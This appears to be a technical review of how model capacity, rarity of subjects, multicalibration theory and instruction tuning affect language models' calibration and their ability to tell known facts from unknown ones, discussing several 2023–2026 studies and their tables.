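Two bits per parameter is probably the most relevant estimate for factual knowledge, since the models in that study could use what they had stored to answer questions. The estimate held across a wide range of model sizes and shapes. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits after training did not reduce capacity, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that, at two bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

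Other estimates suggest that models need far more parameters to store facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a calculation by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data. The two figures concern different collections of facts and different amounts of training, but the gap between them is a reason not to treat bits per parameter as a constant that determines how much a real model knows.

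If a language model can store 2 bits per parameter, lack of capacity is a poor explanation for why it can't tell people it has learned about from people it hasn't. A model with 1 billion parameters could store 2 billion bits. Marking 10 million people as known, accurately enough to reject 99% of unknown people, would take 66 million bits, or about 3% of that capacity.

The stronger argument is that training leaves a model with much less memory for rare facts than its size allows. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed biographies with seven times as much useless text, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20, even though it saw each fact 100 times. Putting a special marker at the start of every useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two. The number of parameters was the same, so the difference came from how training used them.

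Guo and Li also cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues, who trained models on 400,000 synthetic profiles. A model with about 253 million parameters was right about 40% of the time on people who appeared only four times, and one with 7.2 million hallucinated almost all of their details. Guo and Li attribute these errors to limited capacity. That is plausible for the small model, which would have 36 bits per profile if it stored 2 bits per parameter. But the large one would have more than 1,200, so its errors probably arose because it had seen those people too rarely. The memory budget in the theorem can't be used to tell these two causes apart.

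### Facts that follow rules

The theorem assumes that facts follow no pattern, but most real knowledge includes both facts that follow patterns and facts that don't. If Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, a model can work out that Carol is Alice's grandmother and doesn't need to store it.

Xu and colleagues extend the theory to this case. They divide the information that a model holds about its training data into information about rules, information about separate facts, and information about which examples happened to be in the training set. If the total is at most C bits and the model recalls all n separate facts, the share of non-facts that it accepts is at least

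2^(−(C − C_rule − C_gen)/n)

where C_rule is the information needed to identify the rules and C_gen is a minimum for the information about which examples were in the training set, calculated from the gap between the model's performance on training examples and on new ones. For example, suppose a model has 10 bits per separate fact, and learning the rules takes up 4 of them. The lowest possible false-positive rate rises from 0.1% to 1.6%. Rules save memory by making some facts derivable, but they leave less for the facts that remain.

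Researchers trained transformers with 0.66 to 18.4 million parameters on invented family-style relations. Each network learned 24,704 separate facts and about as many that followed from rules. Larger networks accepted fewer false statements, but networks of the same size generally accepted more when there were 6,400 rules instead of 16 or 256.

This result fits the theory, but the way errors were measured makes the cause hard to determine. The researchers set the threshold for acceptance at the lowest score of any true fact, including those that follow from rules. If a network learns one such fact badly, its threshold falls and it accepts more false statements, even if it remembers separate facts as well as before. The extra errors with 6,400 rules could therefore come partly from rules that the network had not mastered. The researchers also did not measure how much information went to rules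 and how much to facts.

### Sparse, closed and labelled worlds

The theorem also assumes that facts are a tiny share of all plausible statements. Guo and Li varied this share while keeping the number of facts fixed. At densities of 0.3% and 3%, the networks were 12–20% above the theoretical minimum, and at 30% they were 40–45% above it. (The paper also gives 0.3% as the density of its main experiment, although 15,145 strings out of 26¹⁵ would be vastly sparser.)

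The theory probably fails when 30% of statements are true because the divergence no longer measures the memory used to record which ones are true. Recording exactly which ones takes at most 2.9 bits per fact, as with 30 birthdays out of 100, yet one of the networks had a divergence of 3.9 bits per fact. This matters for yes-or-no questions and short multiple-choice tests, where a large share of the candidate answers is true and the sparse formula overstates the memory needed to tell true answers from false ones.

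Another assumption is a closed world, in which every statement outside the stored set counts as false. In reality, some of those statements are true, such as the correct birthday of a person the training text never mentions. This matters less for self-knowledge, because a model that has never seen the date should decline to give it. But the assumption does exclude errors caused by facts missing from the training text. A real model can make these errors as well as those caused by limited memory, so more memory would remove only some of its errors.

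The most favourable assumption for the networks is that training includes labelled non-facts. In these experiments, half of every batch consisted of false statements labelled "false". Ordinary text contains few such labels, and it rarely includes questions about people it never mentions elsewhere, answered with "I don't know". The lower bound holds for any training method, so it still applies to a model trained on ordinary text, but there is no reason to expect such a model to come within 12% or even 22% of the bound.

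Even with labels, the relative weight given to facts and non-facts matters. At a density of 0.3%, giving facts four times the weight of non-facts reduced the information per fact from 1.81 to 1.58 bits. With the best possible use of memory, that reduction would raise the share of non-facts mistaken for facts from 29% to 34%. Guo and Li therefore advise developers to emphasise rejecting non-facts during training.

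### Looking things up

Like Guo and Li, Xu and colleagues expect retrieval to help, because a model that searches a collection of documents before answering no longer has to store every fact in its parameters. A model that always searches doesn't need to mark which people it knows, because it can decline to answer when the search finds nothing. It still depends on the collection being complete and correct.

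A model that searches only when it is unsure still needs a membership test, but the test can use much less memory, because treating a known fact as unknown only leads to an unnecessary search. If the model recognises half of the facts it has stored and looks up the rest, it needs 2.3 bits per fact to keep the false-positive rate at 1%, compared with 6.6 if it has to recognise them all.

### Predictable obscurity

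Telling known facts from unknown ones also takes less memory if the facts a model hasn't learned have something in common. For example, a model might have learned about most heads of government and very few village councillors. A rule for declining questions about village councillors takes the same amount of memory whether the model has learned about a thousand people or ten million.

Suppose rules of this kind exclude 90% of strangers without excluding anyone the model knows. To answer for only 1% of all strangers, the model now has to reject nine in ten of those who remain, which takes 3.3 bits per known person instead of 6.6. For 10 million people, this saves 33 million bits. Each time a rule halves the number of plausible strangers, the model needs one bit less for every person it knows.

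Assuming that facts are random excludes the cases in which self-knowledge could take the least memory. In practice, whether a model is likely to know an answer is partly predictable from the question's subject, language and level of detail. However, a small network may be unable to pick up all of these clues.

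## Recognising the rare cases where a model is weak

A model can apply a rule such as "lower confidence on every question about village councillors" only if it can recognise those questions. Average calibration does not measure this ability.

Suppose 90% of the questions a model receives are ordinary, and it gets 95% of them right. The other 10% are unusual, and it gets 50% of them right. If it gives every answer 90.5% confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but its confidence is 40.5 percentage points too high on the unusual questions.

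Stating 95% confidence on ordinary questions and 50% on unusual ones would fix this, and would also raise the AUROC from 0.5 to 0.74. To do this, the network must use some of its capacity to compute a feature, meaning an internal quantity that differs between the two kinds of question.

A crude feature helps less than one might expect. Suppose it flags 80% of the unusual questions and mistakenly flags 5% of the ordinary ones. The model gets about 66% of flagged questions and 94% of the others right. If it reports those percentages as its confidence, it is calibrated on average, but its mean confidence on unusual questions is 72%, 22 points above its accuracy on them. A small network could therefore have information about its weak spots and still be badly overconfident there.

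Recognising a very rare group also does little to reduce the training loss. Squared loss is the squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). If a group makes up a share π of the inputs and its accuracy differs from that of the rest by d, recognising it lowers the average loss by π(1 − π)d². This reduction is 0.018 in the example, but it would be only 0.0002, about 90 times smaller, if one question in 1,000 were unusual. When a network can compute only a limited number of features, training will favour those that reduce the loss more.

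### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration, or calibration within many overlapping groups, in 2018 as a fairness requirement for predictions about people. Let x be an input, y an outcome that is either 0 or 1, and f(x) the predicted probability that y is 1. For self-knowledge, y is 1 when the model's answer is right, and f(x) is its confidence. The definition uses a class C of auditors, which are functions c that take x and f(x) and return a number between −1 and 1. The predictor is multicalibrated with tolerance γ if, for every auditor in C,

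|E[c(x, f(x)) · (y − f(x))]| ≤ γ

If an auditor returns 1 for members of a group and 0 for everything else, the left side is the group's share of the inputs times the gap between the model's accuracy and its average confidence on that group. For the unusual questions this is 0.1 × 0.405, or about 0.04, so the model with constant confidence fails at a tolerance of 0.01 but passes at 0.05. Small groups get weak protection, because a tolerance of 0.01 allows a gap of 10 points in a group that makes up 10% of the inputs and a gap of any size in one that makes up 1%.

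The choice of auditors matters just as much. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) points out that an imperfect predictor is nearly always miscalibrated on some group, such as the inputs it gets wrong. Recognising that group may take a function as complex as the predictor, so it is more reasonable to ask whether a network is calibrated on groups that a much simpler function could recognise.

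### Why minimising loss tends to produce calibration

Rescaling a model's probabilities can lower its training loss if the model makes some kinds of statement too often. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this for strictly proper losses, such as squared loss and cross-entropy, whose expected value is lowest only when the predicted probability is the true one. A predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its outputs would lower its expected loss. For example, if a model is right 70% of the time when it states 80%, replacing 80% with 70% lowers the average squared loss on those answers by 0.01. If every stated probability matches the observed frequency, any change raises the loss.

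Real networks meet this condition only approximately, so the researchers also prove a version for small errors. They define the post-processing gap as the largest reduction in squared loss that a smooth adjustment of the outputs could achieve. They measure calibration error in a smoothed form that avoids grouping answers, and its square is never larger than this gap. If a network is badly calibrated, a simple adjustment would therefore reduce its loss. A deep network could make such an adjustment with a few extra layers, so Błasiok and colleagues think it plausible that good training finds it, provided there is enough training data for the loss on that data to match the loss on new data.

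A very simple model may be unable to represent the adjustment. One example is logistic regression with a single input, which is spread evenly between −3 and 1 for one class and between −1 and 3 for the other. The two classes are equally common, so the true probability of the second class jumps from 0 to one half at −1, and from one half to 1 at 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, and the curve with the lowest loss is miscalibrated. A constant prediction of one half would be calibrated, but it has a higher loss. Average calibration therefore needs some capacity, though only a little.

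### Large networks and simple groups

The same reasoning extends to groups. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) considers a network f with n nodes (its basic computing units) and auditors that are networks with k nodes. An auditor c finds a violation of size β when the average of c·(y − f) is β. Adding β·c to the prediction, and keeping the result between 0 and 1, then reduces the squared loss by at least β². In the example, this lowers confidence on the unusual questions from 90.5% to about 86.5%, and repeating the step gradually brings it towards 50%.

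A single network that computes f, c and the correction needs n + k + 2 nodes. A violation therefore proves that a slightly larger network could do better, but not that f is bad for its size. To close this gap in the argument, let OPT(n) be the lowest loss that any network with n nodes can achieve. If k + 2 extra nodes would lower this by no more than α, then a network whose loss is within ε of OPT(n) cannot have a violation larger than √(α + ε). Since OPT(n) lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as n grows, it can drop by more than α at only a limited number of sizes. The theorem follows:

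For all but at most (k + 2)/α network sizes n, every n-node network whose loss is within ε of the minimum is multicalibrated against all k-node auditors to within √(α + ε).

With 100-node auditors, a tolerance of 0.05 and a network that exactly minimises the loss, up to 40,800 sizes can be exceptional. The theorem does not identify them, and they could all be the smallest sizes. The guarantee can fail only where capacity is short, meaning that a few more nodes would substantially reduce the loss.

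The researchers prove that such failures occur for a simpler class of predictors, those that can read only a fixed number of input bits. The outcome is the majority vote of m random bits. If a predictor leaves k of them unread, the majority of those k bits carries information about its errors, however well it uses the rest. With 101 bits, a predictor that reads 90 has a violation of more than 0.10 against an auditor that reads the other 11. All the small predictors fail in this construction. The proof does not cover neural networks, but it shows that too little capacity can make a recognisable error in confidence unavoidable.

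For rarer groups, the guarantee could fail at many more network sizes. Limiting overconfidence to 10 points in a group that makes up 10% of the inputs requires a tolerance of 0.01, which raises the number of possible exceptions to about 1 million. For a group that makes up 1%, it is about 102 million. These are upper limits, and a much smaller network might do well in practice. Błasiok and colleagues also show that training can avoid the exceptions by choosing the network's size as well. If it minimises the loss plus a penalty of α/(k + 2) per node, the resulting network is always multicalibrated and has at most (k + 2)/α nodes.

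The theorem assumes that training comes close to the lowest loss possible for the network's size, with unlimited data and computation. It doesn't cover stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, and its guarantee applies only to groups that an auditor can recognise from the input. The researchers suggest that the theorem may be relevant to language models because these are usually trained on each text only once, which keeps the training loss close to the loss on new text. But language models learn to predict words, and one answer can have many wordings, so calibrated word probabilities don't guarantee calibrated confidence in the answer's meaning. Later training to follow instructions also has a different objective.

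### Confidence on very rare diseases

Few experiments compare confidence across both rarity and model size. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave language models the clinical findings of 2,000 real patients and asked for a ranked list of possible diseases, with a confidence for each. The patients included 939 with an ultra-rare disease, one that affects fewer than 10 people per million. The researchers also report, for four models, how well stated confidence separated right first choices from wrong ones.

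| Model | Accuracy, less rare diseases | Accuracy, ultra-rare diseases | AUROC, ultra-rare diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.5% | 1.7% | 0.571 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% | 4.6% | 0.509 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.5% | 4.2% | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40.6% | 4.3% | 0.905 |

Llama-3.1-8B and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen were about equally accurate on ultra-rare diseases, but only Qwen's confidence was informative. Higher accuracy therefore cannot explain the difference, though it might in many other comparisons between small and large models. Llama gave so many answers the same confidence that no confidence threshold could select fewer than 92% of the cases.

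These results suggest that size helps, but the evidence is limited. Each AUROC depends on about 40 right answers, or about 16 for the smallest model. Size is also not the only difference between the models, because Llama belongs to another family and two of the three Qwen models were built to handle images as well as text.

The largest of the four was also badly overconfident. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.42 on less rare diseases to 0.73 on ultra-rare ones. Its accuracy fell by 36 points, but if its confidence was too high throughout, its average confidence fell only from about 83% to about 77%. It could rank its answers within the ultra-rare group but hardly lowered its confidence for the group as a whole. When the researchers used the average log-probability of the model's words instead of its stated confidence, the AUROC fell from 0.79 on less rare diseases to 0.36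 on ultra-rare ones, where wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones.

Good discrimination is of limited use when so few answers are right. If a model answers a share p of cases correctly and a user accepts a share c of its answers, at most p/c of the accepted answers can be right. At 4.3% accuracy, at least 57% of the most confident tenth of answers would be wrong, even with a perfect ranking.

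Much larger models did better on the rare cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen had the same accuracy on less rare diseases (40.5%). On ultra-rare diseases, DeepSeek was right in 15.8% of cases and Qwen in 4.2%, a difference that would not have appeared in a test that left those diseases out.

### Obscure subjects and familiar names

Most other measurements of rare cases do not compare models of different sizes. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that models make more errors on less popular subjects without becoming proportionally less confident.

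Weak cases are hard to recognise partly because a familiar wrong answer can look convincing. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) sorted models' answers to multiple-choice questions by how popular the chosen option was. Average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59, while accuracy fell from 45% for the least popular choices to 3% for the most popular. When the right answer was "none of the above", the models chose it 11% of the time and the most popular name 34% of the time. The results combine several models, so they do not show whether larger models wrongly choose famous names less often.

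Language models have some information about how obscure an entity is. *TailNLG* (2026) found higher perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, for little-known entities than for well-known ones. But an unexpected name doesn't necessarily mean an unreliable answer, and a model may not use this information to judge how reliable its answers are.

Rarity also does not always reduce the accuracy of what a model states. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared facts that two models produced about 600 entities, measuring each entity's popularity by its number of Wikidata statements. With increasing popularity, the share of claims that were correct rose from 37% to 48% for DeepSeek V3.2 but stayed between 43% and 46% for Llama 4 Scout. Scout recalled only about 9% of the facts at every level of popularity, and a model that states little can avoid some of the errors that come with obscure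 subjects.

Abstention rates can be similarly misleading. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that do not exist. Three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, declined most often, but they also tended to decline more questions about real concepts. Their high scores may partly reflect a general tendency to decline, which requires no ability to recognise invented concepts.

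Hansen and colleagues provide the broadest test for groups chosen in advance. They trained models on nine datasets and measured calibration error in the worst-calibrated of 10 to 20 groups per dataset, before and after a correction designed to make the model multicalibrated. The correction gave simple neural networks little or no improvement on four of five tabular datasets. It helped in five of six combinations of larger networks with image or text data.

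Comparing the group-based correction with one that ignores groups gives some idea of what causes the error. For a network that classified Amazon reviews, adjusting confidence without regard to groups reduced the worst group's error only from 0.094 to 0.078. Hansen and colleagues reduced it to 0.047 with the group-based correction, but accuracy fell by about two points. The network had apparently not used the available information about groups. For a network that detected toxic comments, the correction that ignores groups worked better than the group-based one, so most of the error had a simpler cause. The largest models had about 90 million parameters, and the main comparisons do not test different model sizes on the same task.

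### Too little data or too little capacity

A model might be overconfident on rare subjects because it saw too few examples. If so, a larger network trained on the same text might do no better. Rarity and exposure are hard to separate in existing data. In the disease benchmark, neurofibromatosis type 1 accounts for about a third of the less rare cases. When Jiang and colleagues weighted each disease equally, rather than each patient, the drop in the eight small models' accuracy shrank from 9–25-fold to 2–6-fold, which suggests that a few famous diseases caused much of it. They also cite a study by Chen and colleagues, who found no decline in accuracy with prevalence and attributed the differences they saw to how often PubMed mentions a disease.

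Jiang and colleagues tried to control for exposure by comparing diseases with the same number of cases in the benchmark, and the accuracy gap remained about 95% as large. But the number of cases is only a stand-in for the amount of training text, and a second comparison with matched diseases had just 13 pairs. They also tested a simple program that compares a patient's findings with stored disease profiles. It reached 25.6% on the ultra-rare cases, or 5.2% with a stricter control for overlap between the profiles and the patient records. They conclude that the language models failed to use evidence they were given. But the program has a profile for nearly every disease, while a language model would have had to learn that information from text. The program's success therefore shows that the findings are informative, but it doesn't show that the language models had seen enough text to interpret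 them.

More data can help with rare items even if it contains no more examples of them. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) tested models trained on 10 million or 100 million words. The models trained on 100 million words handled rare words better on average, even when the comparison was between words that appeared equally often in each dataset. The paper also cites earlier work in which larger models did better on rare words when trained on the same data, but it does not resolve how much data and size each contribute. It does not measure the models' confidence.

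Increasing data and size together may bring only slow progress. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested whether a model's average uncertainty over text it generates matches its average loss on human text. Across models from about 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in size reduced the mismatch by roughly 11% for ordinary text and by half for code. They suggest that ordinary text has more rare items than code, so additional text keeps introducing things that a model sees only once. The models' training data also differed, and Cao and colleagues note that they cannot separate its effects from those of size. The test did not measure confidence in particular answers.

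A decisive experiment would hold accuracy on the rare group of questions constant across model sizes, because a model that learns more about a subject also has less ignorance to recognise. Researchers could train networks of different sizes on mostly easy questions, plus a small group whose answers are picked at random from two options. No network could average better than 50% on new questions from that group. A rule that a 100-node network can compute would determine which questions belong to the group, and the researchers would vary the number of training examples from the group independently of network size.

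If small networks stayed overconfident on the random group however many examples they saw, and larger ones did not, capacity would be the cause. If networks of every size became calibrated after enough examples, the cause would be a lack of data. Making the ordinary questions harder would then test whether learning to answer them uses capacity the network needs to learn the rule.

A less controlled version is possible with existing language models. OLMo-3-7B and OLMo-3.1-32B share a pretraining corpus, and *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counted how often people, places and other entities are mentioned in it. Researchers could use these counts to compare the two models' confidence on subjects that appeared equally often, after allowing for differences in accuracy. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the comparison would remove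 the most obvious difference in exposure.

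## Predicting one's own answer before giving it

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It has no separate output for confidence in an answer's meaning, and the same answer can take many forms, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", each with a different probability. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) propose that a model's confidence in the meaning is still calibrated when the model can predict its own answer before it starts to write, whether or not that answer is right. This condition makes more precise the idea that limited computation can limit self-knowledge.

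### Confidence in a meaning

Researchers measure a model's confidence in a meaning by asking it the same question many times. They sample at temperature 1, which leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged, and group the responses by meaning. If 35 of 50 responses mean "Paris", the model's most common answer is Paris and its semantic confidence is 70%. The model is semantically calibrated if its most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, and likewise at every other confidence level.

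The uncertainty shows in how the responses vary and may not appear in any one of them. A user who asks only once has a one-in-five chance of getting "Rome", possibly stated with complete confidence.

Semantic confidence also measures agreement among a model's answers, which doesn't guarantee that they are correct. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, point out that a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

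Nakkiran and colleagues define a more general property, B-calibration. A function B sorts every response z to a prompt x into one of K classes. The model's probability for class k is the total probability of the responses in it:

π_x(k) = Σ p(z | x), summed over all z with B_x(z) = k

Let k* be the class with the highest probability and y the reference answer. The model is B-confidence-calibrated on a set of questions if

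E[1{B_x(y) = k*} − π_x(k*) | π_x(k*)] = 0

where 1{…} equals 1 if the reference answer is in the top class and 0 otherwise. If B groups responses by meaning, this is semantic calibration. If the only possible responses are the letters A to D, it is the ordinary calibration of a multiple-choice test. The definition covers only the top class, so the probabilities of less likely answers can still be wrong.

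### An easy way to lower the loss

Suppose a model has 70% semantic confidence on some group of questions but is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every response with the top meaning by 6/7, and that of every other response by 4/3, would lower the top answer's probability to 60%. This correction raises cross-entropy loss by 0.154 on the questions where the top answer is right and lowers it by 0.288 on the rest, so on average the loss falls by 0.023. The correction treats all wordings of the top answer alike and uses no information about which questions the model gets wrong.

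Every correction in the general family works the same way. It assigns each confidence level c a number τ(c) between −1 and 1, multiplies the probability of every response in the top class by e^τ(c), and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. In the example, τ(0.7) is about −0.44. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly B-confidence-calibrated if and only if no correction in this family lowers its loss, a property they call local loss optimality. The proof adapts the link between loss and calibration that Błasiok and colleagues established for ordinary predictors.

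A version for imperfect models gives the minimum amount that miscalibration adds to the loss. If confidence is 10 percentage points too high throughout, some correction of this kind lowers the loss by at least 0.02 per question.

### Applying the correction token by token

A language model cannot adjust the probability of a whole response directly. To answer "Paris" less often, it has to change the probabilities of individual tokens, starting with the first. Let g be the probability that the response will end up in the top class if the model writes a particular token next. Nakkiran and colleagues show that the corrected probability of that token is proportional to

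(original probability) × [1 + (e^τ(c) − 1) · g]

In the example, e^τ(c) is 9/14. If the first token is "Paris", g is 1, and after rescaling the correction multiplies that token's probability by 6/7. If it is "Rome", g is 0 and the factor is 4/3. If it is "The", the chance of ending with Paris might still be 70%. In that case the probability of "The" stays the same, and the correction comes later, when the model reaches the city's name.

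A very small circuit can do this arithmetic. Supplying c and g is the hard part, because the network must have information about what its response is likely to be, even before it produces the first token. It does not need information about whether that response is correct.

### Which steps have proofs

| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated exactly when no correction in the family lowers its loss | Proved |
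| Pretraining leaves no easily learned correction unused | Assumed |
| A small circuit can apply any correction in the family, given c and g | Proved |
| If a model can easily learn to predict its distribution of answers from the question alone, it will be calibrated | Conjectured, with experimental support |

The assumption about pretraining is fairly weak, because it does not require training to find the best possible network. Błasiok and colleagues' theorem about large networks partly supports it.

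The assumption must also hold for each kind of question separately. A model could have a low loss on its training text overall and still be overconfident about trivia. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model will be calibrated on several datasets at once if it can also tell which one a question comes from. Telling maths problems from trivia is easy, but recognising an obscure group of questions within a dataset is much harder, so the theory does not solve the problem of rare cases.

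The theory also does not cover questions unlike the training text. The researchers would not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, for example, because a model that imitates people who share a misconception may repeat it nearly every time it answers.

The conjecture goes further than the proof. The proof requires the value of g at every token, while the conjecture concerns only the point before the first token, which is probably where the answer is hardest to predict. The conjecture also claims that training would find a small circuit for this, rather than only that one could exist, and no theorem covers that step. One advantage is that researchers can test the condition without knowing any right answers, because it depends only on what the model would say.

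### Capacity relative to the question

In this theory, how well a model can predict its own answer depends on how much of the computation needed to answer remains when it writes its first token, not on its number of parameters.

Predicting its own answer can be harder for a large model than for a small one, even if the large model is far more likely to be right. A model with 0.5 billion parameters might, for example, split its answers about the capital of Australia 60–40 between Sydney and Canberra. If it answers in one word, the probabilities it computes for that word already contain the split, so predicting its answer takes almost no extra computation. A model with 70 billion parameters that needs 40 lines of algebra to solve a problem can't predict its answer as easily, because if it could get the result from the question alone, it would not need most of the algebra.

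A larger network should still predict more of its answers to a given set of questions, since it can compute more in one pass. But people also use larger models for longer problems. How well a model can predict its answers depends on the gap between what it can compute before it writes and what it computes while writing.

### Tests on base models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. (The paper's main text has "Gemini" instead of "Gemma".) The maths problems came from GSM8K, which is at grade-school level, and OpenMathInstruct-2, which is mostly at competition level. The factual questions came from TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA.

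The models answered in a word or short phrase, in a full sentence, or, on the maths problems only, after writing out their reasoning (chain-of-thought). Each prompt contained five worked examples in the required style. The researchers sampled 50 responses to each question. They grouped short and chain-of-thought maths answers by final result, and used another language model to extract or compare the other answers. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of expected calibration error (ECE).

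The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer in a phrase or a sentence, and nearly all of them were well calibrated. It doesn't predict calibration for chain-of-thought answers or for most instruction-tuned models, and many of those were not well calibrated. The calibration errors of three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2 are an example.

| Model and answer style | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 14 billion |
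|---|---|---|---|
| Base, short answer | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, chain-of-thought | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Instruction-tuned, short answer | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Instruction-tuned, sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Instruction-tuned, chain-of-thought | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

Training and answer style change the error by a factor of ten or more, while model size changes it very little. But the errors near 0.95 are suspiciously large. They imply that the instruction-tuned models gave the same short answer almost every time and were wrong on about 95% of the problems, so the answer format may have caused part of the failure.

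Chain-of-thought made the base models underconfident on maths. Their most common answer was nearly always right on GSM8K, but it made up only a slim majority of their answers or less. If 30 of 50 chains of reasoning reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones, semantic confidence is only 60%. To correct this, the model would have to favour, from its first words, the lines of reasoning that lead to its most common answer. According to the theory, it fails because it cannot yet predict which ones will lead there.

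Difficulty alone does not explain the miscalibration, because the same base models were calibrated on the same maths problems when they answered immediately. Chain-of-thought reasoning also does not always raise or always lower confidence. Instruction-tuned models that used it were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

### The effect of size

Nakkiran and colleagues report that semantic calibration "does not depend significantly on model size for base models" when they answer without chain-of-thought. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated.

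Their closer analysis uses accuracy as a stand-in for scale, because companies often do not publish how much data and computation they used. Among base models without chain-of-thought, accuracy was not correlated with calibration error. This shows that more capable base models are not better calibrated, but it is not quite a result about parameter count, because accuracy also reflects the quality of the training data and specialised training, such as the extra maths in some of the Qwen models.

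An overconfident model's calibration error cannot exceed the share of questions it gets wrong. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time can be overconfident by at most 20 percentage points on average. Apart from this limit, the researchers saw little relation between accuracy and calibration error. In underconfident models, calibration error tended to shrink as accuracy approached 100%, but the researchers are unsure whether that pattern is robust.

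Earlier studies found that base models' calibration on multiple-choice questions improves with size. The more recent *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares a smaller and a larger model from each of three families on MMLU, using the probabilities the models gave to the four options. The last column below, calculated from the reported accuracies, gives the error each instruction-tuned model would have if it were 100% confident in every answer it chose.

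| Model | ECE, base | ECE, instruction-tuned | ECE with 100% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

The base models show no consistent benefit from size. After instruction tuning, the larger model in every family has the lower error, but most of the difference comes from its higher accuracy. Both Gemma models are about as overconfident as they could be at their accuracy, and each Llama model has slightly more than half the maximum error possible at its accuracy. Shen also attributed the falling error in the Qwen2.5 family mainly to higher accuracy.

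Size may matter more when a base model judges an answer that someone else supplies. In that test, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured an error of 0.19 for the smaller Llama and 0.03 for the larger one. But Qwen's error fell only from 0.16 to 0.13, and Gemma's rose from 0.02 to 0.04.

A calibrated model can have the same confidence on every question, so models of different sizes can all have good semantic calibration and still differ in self-knowledge. The theory does not specify how much capacity a network needs to vary its confidence informatively from question to question.

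### Testing self-prediction directly

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the theory's central condition. They trained a small LoRA adapter on each of five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to output the model's own final answer directly from the question. For chain-of-thought, the adapter had to predict the answer that the reasoning would have produced, without generating the reasoning.

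The training data consisted of GSM8K questions with 50 of the model's own answers to each. A perfect adapter would reproduce the same mix of answers, including the wrong ones. For each adapter, the researchers measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's actual distribution of answers and the predicted one on 2,000 held-out questions. They then compared this divergence with the original model's calibration error.

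Five models each answered in three styles, giving 15 cases. The original model was well calibrated in the cases where the adapter predicted the answers well. Prediction was poor and calibration error was high in the chain-of-thought cases and when the smallest model answered in full sentences.

The small model's failure is the clearest sign of a size effect in these experiments. When it answers in a sentence, the model must prepare a number while choosing words that may come before it, and 0.5 billion parameters may be too few to predict the number reliably. The larger models managed this on the same questions. The result fits the idea of a relative limit, in which a smaller network can predict less far ahead.

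The test is suggestive but limited evidence for the theory in general. It covers one family of models and one dataset, and much of the correlation comes from the contrast between chain-of-thought and the other answer styles. Chain-of-thought also makes responses longer and more varied, which could affect calibration for reasons unrelated to self-prediction. A stronger test would compare problems with short and long derivations within the same answer style.

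### What instruction tuning changes

The theory requires training with cross-entropy or a similar loss that rewards accurate probabilities. Training that rewards only right answers pushes semantic confidence towards 100%, even when accuracy is lower. Suppose a model's best guess has a 60% chance of being right and its only alternative has a 40% chance. If the model gives each answer as often as that answer is likely to be right, it is right 52% of the time. If it always gives its best guess, it is right 60% of the time and earns more reward, but its semantic confidence is 100%.

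Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a Mistral model. The base model and a version trained to imitate example responses, both trained with cross-entropy, were better calibrated than a version trained further with direct preference optimisation, a method that teaches a model to favour some responses over others. Size cannot explain the difference, because all three versions have 7 billion parameters. The comparison covers only one line of models. In the abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they blame "instruction-tuning procedures" in general, whereas in the earlier version they blamed reinforcement learning.

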